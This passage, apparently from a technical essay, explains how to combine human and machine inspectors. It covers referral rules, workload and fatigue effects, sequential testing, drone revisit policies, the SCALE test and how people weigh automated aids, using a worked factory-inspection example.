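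The proof assumes a human who passes every item. Suppose an item is defective only if it lies on the far side of both of two lines. The referral rule can use one line and send everything on the near side to the human, who correctly passes it. The classifier then uses the other line to judge the rest. An efficient way to train the rule and classifier together would therefore also find the two lines efficiently, and researchers already knew that finding them was hard.

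This result describes the worst case, and real data may be much easier. For moderately sized problems, Mozannar and colleagues give an exact method using mixed-integer linear programming, in which a solver searches over yes-or-no variables subject to linear constraints. Each training item has one variable for whether it goes to the human and another for whether the classifier gets it wrong, so 1,000 items need 2,000 variables. For larger problems, they designed a new surrogate loss that can recover an error-free pair if one exists. They report that it also performs about as well as earlier methods with more complex classifiers.

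All of this assumes that the human's error rates stay the same however many items the human receives, which is hard to believe of a person with limited time in a shift.

### When the human has limited time

A limit on the human's time works like a fixed penalty on each review. If the human can review only 52 items, the manager should choose the same ones as if each review carried a penalty of 0.3 units, because that penalty narrows the range of probabilities for which items are referred until 52 items remain.

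Referring more items can raise the total cost if the extra work makes the human less accurate. Suppose the human has the usual rates with 52 items, but has to rush with about twice as many and then has a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15. The total cost is 72 with 52 referrals and about 74 with twice as many, even if the manager adjusts the thresholds to the new rates. The total rises because the human also becomes less accurate on the first 52 items, which outweighs the benefit of reviewing more.

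The model by Hyun and colleagues, in which an operator does best at a moderate workload, gives a formula for this effect. Their machine labels the objects it can't classify as unknown, and the operator judges those. The operator's workload *W* is the probability that the machine refers an object. With *a* as the operator's best possible accuracy, the model sets

accuracy = 0.5 + (4*a* − 2)(*W* − *W*²)

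An operator whose best accuracy is 90% reaches it when half of all objects are unknown. Accuracy falls to 80% when a quarter or three quarters are unknown, and to 64% when one in ten is. By this formula, the human on the line would be nearly useless if 104 of 1,000 items were referred, and the manager might do better to also refer some easy items to keep the human busy.

There is little reason to trust the formula that far. Hyun and colleagues based its shape on the Yerkes–Dodson law, which comes from a 1908 study of stimulus strength and habit formation, and they warn that the law isn't a definitive rule. They tested the model only numerically, without human operators. Boredom may well make people careless, but it seems unlikely that someone with only one radar image to judge all morning would do no better than chance.

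In the calculations, the team was never worse than the machine alone, which is unsurprising, because a designer can always set the two thresholds equal and refer nothing to the person. The optimisation gave different answers from different starting points, so a designer using this model would have to run it from several.

### Measuring the effect of workload

A better approach is to measure how accuracy changes with workload. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, in *Decision Referrals in Human-Automation Teams*, developed a method in 2021 that needs only the human's hit rate and false-alarm rate at each workload. It starts with a batch of items that the machine has already scored, then proceeds as follows:

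1. Pick a number of items for the human, say seven, and look up the human's error rates at that workload.
2. For each item, calculate how much a human verdict would save at those rates. They call this the item's index.
3. Choose the seven items with the highest indices and add up the savings.
4. Repeat for every other possible number of items, and use the number with the largest total.

For a given workload, an item's index doesn't depend on which other items the human receives, so referring the items with the highest indices is optimal. The method again refers the items nearest to one half if defective and sound items are equally common, both errors are equally serious, and the human makes the best use of the evidence.

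The same researchers later tested the method on people in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*. Participants watched a simulated radar screen and clicked on moving dots to see details such as speed, altitude and origin. They had to follow a printed decision tree to label each object hostile or non-hostile.

The first experiment measured the effect of workload. After three practice rounds, each participant had 24 two-minute rounds, each with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. If a participant ran out of time, the computer labelled the remaining objects at random. The researchers excluded 10 of the 28 participants because they had classified fewer than 55% of their objects.

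A simple model matched the average hit and false-alarm rates to within 0.1. It assumes that people take 12 seconds per object, follow the tree correctly for the first ten objects and leave the rest to the computer's coin toss. With 15 objects, the model predicts a hit rate of about 75% and a false-alarm rate of about 20%, slightly worse than the automation's 81% and 18%.

Much of the decline may therefore come from the time limit and the random labels given to unreached objects, with little change in how well people judged the objects they reached. Participants could also rest between rounds, so the experiment provides no evidence about fatigue. On a real inspection line, items that the person never reaches could go back to the machine to be judged, which would be better than labelling them at random.

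The second experiment compared two ways of choosing what to refer. Fourteen new participants (after one exclusion) worked through 12 batches of 30 objects under both policies, in random order. The penalty was 12 for a miss and 8 for a false alarm. The blind policy used the average error rates to set a workload of seven objects per batch and picked the objects at random. The optimal policy used the index and rarely referred more than nine per batch. Over the 12 batches, each participant judged 84 objects under the blind policy and between 70 and 100 under the optimal one.

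The optimal policy cost less, with a paired t-statistic of 25.6 and a p-value of about 10⁻¹². This shows that the advantage was very consistent across participants, which isn't the same as a large advantage. In the simulations that accompany the experiment, the saving was at least 15%. (The paper also reports a "worst-case" comparison with a t-statistic of 5. As described, it adds a standard deviation to the blind policy's cost and subtracts one from the optimal policy's, which would favour the optimal policy. The description may simply have the signs the wrong way round.)

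Random referral is a weak baseline. Only the simulations include a more useful comparison, a third policy that referred the same number of objects every time but chose them by the index. It did almost as well as the optimal policy, so most of the benefit seems to come from choosing the right items. A manager could therefore give the human a steady workload without losing much performance.

Encouragingly, the policy also worked even though the judgements violated the index's assumption of conditional independence. The automation used a cruder version of the human's decision tree, and both drew on the same details about each object.

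### Fatigue and queues

Workload also builds up over a shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the usual 50. In the paper's model, the human's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines with every further referral. One example curve starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and eventually falls towards 70%.

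Under these conditions, a referral early in the shift leaves the human more tired for every later item. A fixed pair of thresholds does not account for this. Zhang and colleagues instead train a referral rule that depends on both the item and the number of earlier referrals, while keeping the total number of referrals within set limits. They report higher accuracy than existing methods for the same share of referrals.

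The tests used simulated tired humans, and the referral rule was learned on the same kind of curve that generated their errors. Their chance of an error depends only on the workload, so every image is equally hard for them at a given moment. They also never recover during a session, and watching the machine work doesn't tire them. The results show that a referral rule can exploit fatigue that follows a regular pattern, but whether real fatigue is regular enough remains open.

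Queues raise the cost of a look in a similar way. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a referred item joins a queue for an expert, and the system receives the right answer only after the expert has dealt with it, so the cost of referral depends on how congested the queue is. On the line at a cost ratio of 5, if a backlog raised the cost of a look from 0.1 to 0.3 units, the manager should pass items with probabilities between 4.9% and 9.8%, and scrap those between 32% and 42%, instead of referring them.

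A manager may also have to start before knowing how good each inspector is. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most earlier referral methods learn their rules offline, from a record of past decisions. The paper studies the harder problem of learning what each person or machine is good at during the work, without exceeding anyone's long-run capacity.

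### Buying part of a human judgement

The manager may need only part of the assessment from the human, such as how deep a scratch is, and can leave the rest to the machine. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, work out which of several questions are worth asking the human.

Under a linear model, the value of asking one question is

(importance of the answer)² × (variance in the answer that the machine's assessments can't predict)

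Both factors matter. Suppose the depth of a scratch has an importance of 3, but the machine measures it so well that the unpredictable part has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The value of asking about it is 3² × 0.1² = 0.09. Surface finish has an importance of only 1, but if the machine judges it badly and the standard deviation is 0.5, the value of asking is 1² × 0.5² = 0.25, so the manager should ask about the finish. Asking about something irrelevant to the decision has no value, even if the human and the machine disagree about it completely.

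Tan and colleagues tested this on about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality and the rigour of the evidence, and had language models rate every paper on all ten. The task was to predict the human reviewers' average score for each paper.

When asked directly for a score, GPT-5-mini was wrong by 1.9 points on average. A statistical model trained on its ten ratings reduced the error to about 0.7, and adding the human assessment of one well-chosen aspect reduced it to below 0.55. With either of the two GPT models, two or three human assessments were enough to match the accuracy of a prediction from all ten. Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose ratings were less accurate, needed four or five.

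Choosing the aspects on which human and machine were most likely to disagree worked less well, as the formula suggests. Choosing different aspects for each paper also did worse than using the same ones throughout. There were too few papers to reliably learn a rule that adapts to each one, though in principle such a rule should do at least as well. A factory with a short inspection record could easily have the same problem, and might do better with one fixed question for every referred item.

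Tan and colleagues conclude that 20% to 30% of the human information is enough, but providing it may take reviewers more than 20% to 30% of the work. A language model extracted the human assessments from finished reviews, and no reviewer was asked about one aspect separately. The reviewers had presumably read the whole paper and formed an overall opinion of it. That opinion probably influenced what they wrote about each aspect, which would make any single assessment a better guide to the final score than one from someone who had checked only that aspect. Judging the rigour of a paper's evidence also requires reading most of the paper. The savings would be more convincing for questions that a person can answer separately, such as the depth of a scratch.

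## When to look again and when to stop

So far, each inspector has looked at an item at most once. If the verdicts leave an item in doubt, someone can look again, and the manager needs a rule for when to stop. Abraham Wald published the standard rule, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945.

### Adding up the evidence

Wald's test keeps a running total for each item, starting at zero and adding the logarithm of each verdict's likelihood ratio. The inspector keeps looking until the total reaches an upper or lower bound. The manager rejects the item if the total reaches the upper bound and passes it if the total reaches the lower one.

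The bounds depend on the error rates that the manager will tolerate. Suppose the upper bound is log 20, or about 3.0. Any series of verdicts that reaches it is at least 20 times more probable for a defective item than for a sound one. All such series together have a probability of at most 1 for a defective item, so they have a probability of at most 1/20 for a sound one. The false-alarm rate therefore can't exceed 5%. The same argument works for misses, so

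upper bound = log(1 / tolerated false-alarm rate)

lower bound = −log(1 / tolerated miss rate)

A flag from the human on the line adds 2.08 to the total and a pass subtracts 1.50. With bounds of ±3.0, two flags in a row are enough to reject an item and two passes are just enough to ship it. After one of each, the total is 0.58 and the human looks again.

If every look is independent, Wald's test needs only two looks for about four items in five, and the average is 2.7. On the 1,000 items, it makes about 4 misses and 14 false alarms, compared with 20 and 90 for a single look. Giving every item three looks and taking the majority verdict would be more work and make about 10 misses and 25 false alarms. Wald's test does better because the extra looks go to items on which the verdicts conflict.

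People may weigh evidence in much the same way within a single look. Srivastava and Bullo point to findings in cognitive psychology that sequential tests describe human choices between two options well. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* uses a continuous version, in which evidence drifts towards the right answer at a rate μ while random noise of size σ pushes it around. For an operator who starts with no leaning and must answer after a time *T*,

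probability of being right = Φ(μ√*T* / σ)

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. If one minute of viewing gives 84% accuracy, four minutes give 98%.

The paper combines the operator's verdicts from many visits to a region using CUSUM, a variant of Wald's test in which the running total can't fall below zero. Without this limit, a long run of quiet visits would outweigh the first signs of an intruder, who may arrive at any time.

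### Why repeated looks add less than the formula says

The human's second look at an item is unlikely to be independent of the first. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 defective items have hairline cracks, and the human misses 60% of those and 10% of the others. The probability that a defective item gets two passes is then

0.2 × 0.6² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 8%

Squaring the overall miss rate of 20% gives only 4%. Two passes should therefore subtract 2.3 from the total instead of 3.0, which isn't enough to ship the item.

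A manager who ignored this and ran the test with the original numbers would miss about 13 of the 100 defective items, although the test is supposed to miss no more than 5 on average. About 12 of the 13 would be hairline cracks, as many as the human misses with a single look.

Stricter bounds wouldn't solve the problem. On a hairline crack, each look changes the total by an average of

0.4 × 2.08 − 0.6 × 1.50 = −0.07

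so the total slowly drifts towards the lower bound. With extremely strict bounds, the human would look at each crack many times, and the manager would end up shipping nearly all of them with great confidence.

Even this example is optimistic, because it assumes that repeated looks at the same crack are independent. A person may remember the first verdict and repeat it, and a scratch hidden by glare will still be hidden if the lamp hasn't moved.

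A second look is worth more if the conditions improve. Suppose the human can re-examine an item under a microscope, with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.03, and the errors are independent of those in the first look. If the human is the only inspector and the cost ratio is 5, a second look is worth this much, in units of one false alarm:

| First verdict | Second look, same conditions | Second look, microscope |
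|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Pass | 0 | 0.09 |

The first column also assumes independence, so if anything its figures are too generous. One more verdict from the same human barely changes what the manager should do, so asking for it is almost useless here.

### Spending a limited number of revisits

Often the inspector can take a second look at only a few items, for example because a drone is low on fuel or the factory has one microscope and an hour to use it. Using a second look now then has to be worth more than saving it for an item that nobody has seen yet.

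Dynamic programming solves this kind of problem by working backwards from the last decision. Suppose the inspector has one revisit left, and the gain from using it on any object is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The inspector learns each object's gain on reaching it and can't return to that object later.

At the last object, there is no reason to save the revisit, so it brings an average gain of 0.5. With one object still to come, the inspector should therefore use the revisit now if the current gain exceeds 0.5. Half the time it does, and the average gain is then 0.75. The rest of the time, the inspector waits and gets 0.5 on average. A revisit with two objects left to see is therefore worth

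½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.625

which becomes the threshold when two objects are still to come. If *V* is the threshold at one step, the threshold with one more object to come is (1 + *V*²)/2.

The same method works for two revisits. The threshold is then the difference between the value of having two revisits for the remaining objects and the value of having one:

| Objects still to come | Threshold with one revisit left | Threshold with two left |
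|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.742 | 0.579 |
| 10 | 0.861 | 0.775 |

The inspector should be more selective about revisits when many items remain, and less selective when more revisits are available. On the line, the microscope gains 0.40 after a flag and 0.09 after a pass. The human flags 17% of items, so when one item remains, saving a revisit for it gains about 0.14 on average. If the human can use the microscope only once, they should use it on the first flagged item, or on the last item if none is flagged.

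*A Sequential Stochastic Assignment Problem* (Derman, Lieberman and Ross, 1972) covers this kind of choice in general. *Sequential Inspection Under Capacity Constraints* finds a similar rule for batches that pass through several stages of manufacturing, such as semiconductor wafers. The best policy is again a series of thresholds, but with a random choice at one or two of them so that the average workload exactly matches capacity.

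### Drones that wait for an answer

In the 2000s, researchers working with the US Air Force Research Laboratory applied dynamic programming to drones. *Operator Aided Decision Processes for UAVs in a Stochastic Environment* (Baker, Girard and colleagues, 2008) describes a small aircraft that finds objects of interest from about 1,000 feet and sends even smaller drones to film them from about 100 feet. An operator on the ground checks the images for a distinguishing feature, such as a weapon. A drone may return to an object for a second look, but it has limited fuel and the operator takes time to answer.

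Pachter, Darbha and Chandler, in *Sequential Inspection Using Loitering* (2007), worked out how long the drone should wait. If it flies on at once and has to come back, the revisit takes at least twice as long as the operator's delay. It can circle near the object instead, but that also burns fuel. The drone therefore circles up to a time limit. If the operator answers before the limit, it revisits the object, and otherwise it moves on. For a limit *u*, the expected number of revisits is the sum of two parts:

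- if the answer comes within *u*: 1, plus the revisits that the remaining fuel can be expected to buy at later objects
- if it doesn't: only the revisits that the remaining fuel can be expected to buy

each weighted by its probability. The method calculates the best limit for every combination of remaining fuel and remaining objects, again working backwards from the last object. The drone stores the results as a table and looks up the answer in flight.

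For example, suppose the delay is equally likely to be anything up to 200 units of fuel, and a drone has 100 units and two objects to visit. If it gives up on the first object after 50 units, the expected total number of revisits is 0.53. If it is allowed to use all 100 units there, the expected total is 0.625.

Pachter and colleagues ran the calculation for up to 20 objects and 1,000 units of fuel. They report that when fuel is short, the best limit falls as the number of remaining objects rises. This doesn't follow from their equations when all delays up to a maximum are equally likely. In that case, the longer the operator stays silent, the shorter the remaining wait is likely to be, so a drone that has started to wait should keep waiting.

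Giving up early makes sense when a long silence suggests that the operator will take much longer to answer. Suppose the operator answers after 10 time units in half of cases, but is busy in the other half and takes 200. A drone with ten objects and enough fuel to wait 100 units can expect five revisits if it never waits longer than 10 units for an answer. If it always waits for an answer, it can expect only about one, because the first long wait uses up the fuel.

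Their other main finding is more convincing. In the simulations, underestimating the operator's maximum delay greatly reduced the number of revisits, while overestimating it did little harm. The drone leaves just before the answer arrives if the estimate is too low, but usually still gets the answer if it is too high. The exact distribution of delays made little difference in the four variations they tried, though it would presumably matter more if the operator were either quick or very slow.

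The basic model gives every revisit the same value, whatever the operator saw. An extension lets the drone choose between several kinds of revisit, and the more informative ones use more fuel.

### The recogniser that overrode the operator

*Optimal Control of an ATR Module* (Pachter, Chandler and Swaroop Darbha, 2008) presented an earlier model with two inspectors, a drone's operator and an automatic target recogniser, which is a program that classifies what the camera sees. According to Baker and colleagues, the model let the recogniser override the operator when calculating the value of a revisit. If the recogniser reported a target on the second visit, the model set the probability of a target to 1, whatever the operator had said on the first visit.

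This override treats the recogniser's flag as having an infinite likelihood ratio. On the inspection line, an item that the human passes and the machine flags has a 31% chance of being defective, but the override would treat it as certainly defective. It also exaggerates the benefit of looking again, because every positive report from the recogniser appears conclusive.

Baker and colleagues dropped the recogniser for practical reasons. The drones in the scenario didn't carry one, and shadows, glare, noisy data and limited onboard computing power were further reasons not to add one. The researchers didn't test whether the operator was more reliable.

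Their new model has the operator judge the object on both visits and treats the visibility of the feature as a separate uncertainty. If the object has a weapon, the weapon may be visible or hidden on each visit, and the operator may or may not report it, which gives 16 possible outcomes. If the object has no weapon, only the operator's reports can vary, so there are four. The model can therefore represent one of the main reasons a repeated look adds little. If the weapon is on the far side of a truck, a second look from the same direction won't reveal it, but a look from the other side might.

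They then compared three ways of assigning rewards to these outcomes with a benchmark that decided on revisits from the operator's delay alone, using 100 simulations of each:

| Rule for revisits | Real targets, mean score | False targets, mean score | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's delay only | 0.19 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| Sum of reciprocals | 0.61 | 0.07 | 6.2 |
| Mutual information | 0.50 | 2.08 | 7.3 |
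| Hand-picked values | 0.76 | 0.52 | 8.2 |

Mutual information measures how much the operator's second answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the object. All three rules beat the benchmark on the weighted total, which counts a point for a real target nine times as heavily as one for a false target. Their ranking depends on these weights. Without the weights, mutual information comes first by a wide margin, and the sum of reciprocals barely beats the benchmark.

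The scores are also a poor measure of accuracy. A revisit to a real target earns a point whenever the operator's two answers differ, even if the first was right and the second wrong. Better models of the operator needed real data, and Girard (2007), in *Stochastic Dynamic Programming and Operator Models for UAV Operations*, lists flight tests planned to collect it.

### When the machine decides who gets a second look

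By 2016, the researchers had measurements of an operator. In *Optimal Human–Machine Teaming for a Sequential Inspection Operation*, Kalyanam, Pachter, Darbha and two colleagues have the operator label each object a true or false target. A program then decides whether the drone should revisit the object, and from what altitude and angle. The mission allows only a fixed number of revisits.

To determine how far the program should trust the operator's answers, the researchers measured a separate confusion matrix for each set of viewing conditions. Dynamic programming can use these matrices to compare the value of a closer look at the current object with the value of saving the revisit. If the operator often misses targets from high altitude but rarely from low altitude, a "false target" verdict from high altitude may justify a second, lower pass.

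In the experiment, the system had a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 12%, both significantly lower than those of the operator working without the program's help. On the inspection line, someone with these rates would have 12 misses and 45 false alarms, almost as good as the machine's 10 and 45.

The result concerns one operator. The paper suggests only that others "could conceivably" see the same improvement, and the program would presumably need new confusion matrices for each of them. Some of the benefit must also come from simply looking more times. A comparison with the same number of revisits chosen at random would show more clearly how much the program adds by choosing them well.

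Confusion matrices that depend on altitude and angle still leave out the operator's workload and viewing time. In *Choice Modeling of Relook Tasks for UAV Search Missions*, Bertuccelli, Pellegrino and Cummings similarly criticised earlier single-drone models for keeping the operator's error rates fixed. In their data from simulated missions with several drones, the operator's chance of finding a target fell as the search went on, to about 80% after 25 seconds. They therefore proposed abandoning a search at that point and returning to the target later.

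They tested this idea in 50 simulated ten-minute missions, with an automatic rule in place of a human's own choice to look again. Detection improved and the average search became shorter, but the share of all targets found correctly fell slightly, because targets sent back to the queue took time from new ones. The paper measures this share as

share found = detection rate × targets finished per minute / targets arriving per minute

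Suppose two targets arrive per minute. An operator who inspects 1.5 per minute and detects 80% of those finds 60% of all targets. If second looks raise the detection rate to 90% but cut the pace to 1.2 per minute, the operator finds only 54%.

In the paper's distribution of search times, about 44% of searches last longer than 25 seconds, so the rule would send back nearly half the images. It isn't clear that this would help real operators. Long searches may be less accurate simply because some images are hard, and those images would still be hard on a second look.

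Later work also takes viewing time into account. In *UAV Routing for Enhancing the Performance of a Classifier-in-the-loop* (2023), the operator nominates the places to watch, and the machine plans the drone's route and how long to spend at each place. The operator's chance of classifying an event correctly depends on how long the drone stays and how long ago it last visited.

### Choosing the next source of evidence

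In Wald's test, each new piece of evidence comes from the same source. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to a manager who can choose between a cheap, fallible AI and an expensive human. Its method, SCALE, tests a claim about a whole population of items, such as whether 10% or 20% of a lot is defective, and isn't designed to reach the right verdict on each item. A lot may pass because only 10% of it is defective, and most of those defective items may ship uninspected.

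The manager first buys a fixed pool of items and goes through them one at a time. For each item there are three options:

- ask the AI only
- ask the human only
- ask the AI, then decide from its report whether to ask the human as well

The human always gives the true answer in this model, so asking the AI afterwards would add no information. Each answer adds a log likelihood ratio to a running total, as in Wald's test, but here the ratio compares the two possible defect rates.

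Suppose the AI has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, as in the paper's simulations. It flags 32% of items if the defect rate is 20%, and 26% if it is 10%, so a flag adds log(0.32/0.26) = 0.21. If the human then confirms the defect, that adds 0.49. The sum is log 2, or about 0.69, which is what the human's answer would have added alone. This avoids counting the same evidence twice, because the human's later answer adds only the evidence that the AI's report did not already provide.

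That remainder depends on whether the AI flagged or passed the item. If the true defect rate is 20%, checking a flagged item adds 0.080 on average, while checking a passed one adds only 0.014. The manager should therefore send the flagged items to the human first.

Ham and colleagues use such averages to work out a minimum cost for any valid test:

1. The pool must contain at least as many items as a test would need if all the true answers were free.
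2. The evidence must be large enough for the tolerated error rates. If both are 1%, the total must move by an average of at least 4.5 in the right direction.
3. Among all mixtures of the three options that provide this much evidence from the pool, the cheapest one sets the minimum.

At a defect rate of 20%, a human answer moves the total by 0.044 on average, so a human working alone needs at least 101 answers to meet the second condition. An AI report moves it by about 0.009, so the AI alone would need at least 503 reports.

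SCALE applies the cheapest mixture by sending each item directly to the human with some probability and otherwise to the AI. After the AI reports, SCALE refers the item to the human with a probability that depends on the report. These probabilities change with the running total, because the best mixture for confirming a high defect rate can differ from the best one for confirming a low rate. The test stops when the total reaches either bound. If the pool runs out first, SCALE uses a conventional test with a fixed sample size. It reserves part of the tolerated error for this step, so the guarantee holds for the whole procedure.

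Ham and colleagues prove that SCALE stays within the chosen error rates for any sample size. As those rates shrink towards zero, its cost divided by the theoretical minimum approaches 1.

### How much SCALE saves

In the simulations, each item and each AI report cost 1 unit, and the price of a human answer varied. The following table is a rough guide. Its middle columns show the average evidence per 1,000 units spent if the defect rate is 20%, and the last column shows the result that Ham and colleagues report with both error rates at 1%.

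| Price of a human answer | Human only | AI only | AI, then human on flagged items | SCALE's cost against the cheaper single source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.8 | 4.5 | 13.1 | 0.15% higher |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 36% lower |
| 50 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 1.9 | the same |

When human answers are cheap, the manager should ask only the human, and when they are very expensive, the AI should do nearly everything. Combining the two helps at prices in between. At a price of 10, SCALE cost 1,093 units, compared with 1,718 for the human alone and 2,021 for the AI alone. At prices of 5 and 20, it saved about 20% and 21%. Stricter error limits raised the cost of every method but increased SCALE's advantage, which reached 39% when both limits were 0.01%.

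These savings are for a manager who already knows the AI's error rates. Otherwise, SCALE needs a pilot sample, with an AI report and a human answer for every item, to estimate them. It then widens the stopping bounds to allow for errors in those estimates. Ham and colleagues prove that the cost of the pilot becomes negligible compared with the cost of the test as the tolerated error rates shrink.

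In a test of ordinary size, however, the pilot could easily cost more than it saves. To see the AI's reports on 50 defective items at a 10% defect rate, the manager would need about 500 pilot items. These would cost 6,000 units at the middle price, more than five times as much as the test. The pilot makes sense for a manager who tests many lots with the same AI and can reuse the estimates.

Because SCALE moves on to new items, hard defects cause fewer problems than they do when an inspector keeps looking at the same item. The AI may miss every hairline crack, but if cracks are equally common among the defective items in the pilot and in the lot, the measured hit rate already includes those misses. The human's errors are more of a problem. An inspector with the same error rates as the human on the line would flag 17% of the items in a lot with a 10% defect rate, and a test that treated those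 judgements as correct would usually give a defect rate of 20%.

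## How people use a machine's verdict

So far the human and the machine have judged items separately, and the manager has combined their verdicts. Often, though, nobody calculates a combined verdict. A person sees the machine's verdict on a screen, looks at the item, and makes the final decision, so that person has to weigh the machine's verdict against their own judgement as well as inspect the item.

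### Two criteria for one reviewer

An ideal reviewer starts from the odds that the machine's verdict leaves behind. On the line, a machine flag puts the odds of a defect at 2 to 1, and a pass puts them at 2 to 171. At equal costs, rejecting an item takes better than even odds, so the reviewer's own evidence needs a likelihood ratio above

- 0.5 after a machine flag, since 2 × 0.5 = 1
- 85.5 after a machine pass, since 2/171 × 85.5 = 1

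After a flag, the reviewer should reject the item unless it looks at least twice as typical of sound items as of defective ones. After a pass, the reviewer should reject it only if the evidence of a defect is overwhelming. If the costs are unequal, the reviewer divides both thresholds by the cost ratio.

The idea dates from 1985, when Robinson and Sorkin proposed what they called the contingent criterion model. In the same year, Sorkin and Woods analysed an automatic alarm and the person monitoring it as two signal detectors in series. In the bell-curve model, the reviewer's best criterion after each verdict is the logarithm of the required likelihood ratio divided by the reviewer's d′, as *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* sets out. For the human on the line, with d′ at about 2.1, equal costs give:

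| Machine's verdict | Required likelihood ratio | Best criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.5 | −0.33 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| Pass | 85.5 | 2.10 | 0.15 | 0.0008 |

Over 1,000 items, this reviewer makes about 27 errors (16 misses and 11 false alarms), compared with 55 for the machine alone and 32.5 when both must flag an item and the human's criterion stays fixed. At a cost ratio of 5, the human's fixed verdicts were of no use to the manager, but a reviewer using the two best criteria would lower the cost from 95 to about 68.

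### How much the person contributes

Even an ideal reviewer leaves most of the outcome to the machine. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure the person's share. They distinguish a person's assigned duties from causal responsibility, which is the person's actual influence on what happens. Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. With one machine verdict and one final decision, it comes to

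human share = entropy of the decision once the machine's verdict is known / entropy of the decision

If the reviewer always copies the machine, the verdict determines the decision and the share is 0. For the ideal reviewer on the line at equal costs, the share is about 31%. For a reviewer who ignored the machine, it would be 85% rather than 100%, because both parties respond to real defects and the machine's verdict therefore helps to predict the human's. But that reviewer would make 110 errors instead of 27, so maximising the share would be a poor goal for a manager.

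Douer and Meyer apply the model to autonomous weapons and conclude that the human share is often low even when the person performs major functions in the system. The calculation requires full knowledge of how both parties behave and assumes that neither changes over time. It also gives an average over many decisions, so it can't show who caused a particular mistake.

### What people do with a good aid

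Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people with the ideal reviewer in three experiments. Participants looked at squares of random blue and orange dots and decided which colour was more common, which was hard because the split was about 52 to 48. Each of the 113 participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with an automated aid, after practising both. The researchers correctly told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time. The aid gave its answer before the image appeared, and participants learned after every trial whether they had been right.

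The aid raised participants' accuracy from about 84% to 90% and their d′ from roughly 2.2 to 2.7. But the aid alone had a d′ of 3.0, so anyone who always gave the aid's answer would have beaten the average participant.

The researchers calculated the d′ that each participant would have reached with various strategies. Pooled over the three experiments, the differences from what people achieved were:

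| Strategy | Predicted d′ minus observed d′ |
|---|---|
| Weigh both parties' strength of evidence ideally | +1.00 |
| Use the two best criteria | +0.69 |
| Either-may-flag rule | +0.46 |
| Follow the better party | +0.29 |
| Defer to the aid at random, 93% of the time | +0.11 |
| Toss a coin when the two disagree | −0.27 |

Participants moved their criteria in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. The best criteria were −1.19 after one answer from the aid and +1.19 after the other, while participants' fitted averages were −0.54 and +0.60. Shifts of that size would suit an aid that was right 76% to 79% of the time.

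Another model fits the data equally well. In it, people who disagree with the aid defer to it with a fixed probability, however sure they are of their own judgement. But it fits only if participants' deference rates are spread evenly from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley find this implausible and prefer the account in which nearly everyone shifts their criterion too little. People also adjust their criteria too little when researchers change the prevalence or the payoffs, which supports this account.

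In the first and third experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence. Participants could have done much better by deferring to the aid when this number was high and otherwise trusting their own eyes. But they did no better than people did in the second experiment, where the aid gave only its answer. The number was something like "2.14", and participants were told only that higher meant more reliable. Bartlett and McCarley tested different formats in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* and found no effect, though a plainer format might have been expected to help.

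Later experiments show that people waste more of an aid's information as it gets better. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020) tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved performance. Yet people came closest to ideal performance with the worst aid, because they gave it little weight, as they should with an aid that is barely better than guessing. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), a study of 127 people, performance fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which a reviewer should rely on the machine most.

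The same pattern appears in tasks other than judging coloured dots. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports that people used an aid very inefficiently when comparing faces. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people looked for knives in X-ray images with a 93% reliable aid, and did about as well as if they had deferred to it half the time. They used the aid less efficiently than people did with the dots.

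Settling every disagreement by coin toss gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate halfway between those of the two parties. On the line at equal costs, it would produce 82.5 errors, compared with the machine's 55 and the human's 110. Adding a reviewer who decided this way would therefore produce 27.5 more errors than using the machine alone.

### Copying the machine's mistakes

Depending on the machine and the task, people may give a good aid too little weight (disuse) or accept a machine's verdict without enough scrutiny (automation bias). CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter on airport security research, cites several studies in which people complied with alarms more often when a larger share of the alarms were true, which is sensible up to a point.

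An experiment can show automation bias, or excessive reliance on a machine, only if it also counts the cases in which the machine was right. When a missed defect and a scrapped sound item cost the same, the ideal reviewer on the line finds only one or two of the machine's ten misses, though the same person working alone would find eight. Someone who examined only those misses would conclude that the machine's verdicts had made the reviewer careless. But the reviewer is right not to reject more items, because finding more of the ten defects would mean scrapping an even larger number of sound items. If a missed defect cost 20 times as much as a scrapped sound item, the ideal reviewer would find six or seven of the ten, so finding only one or two would be a real failure.

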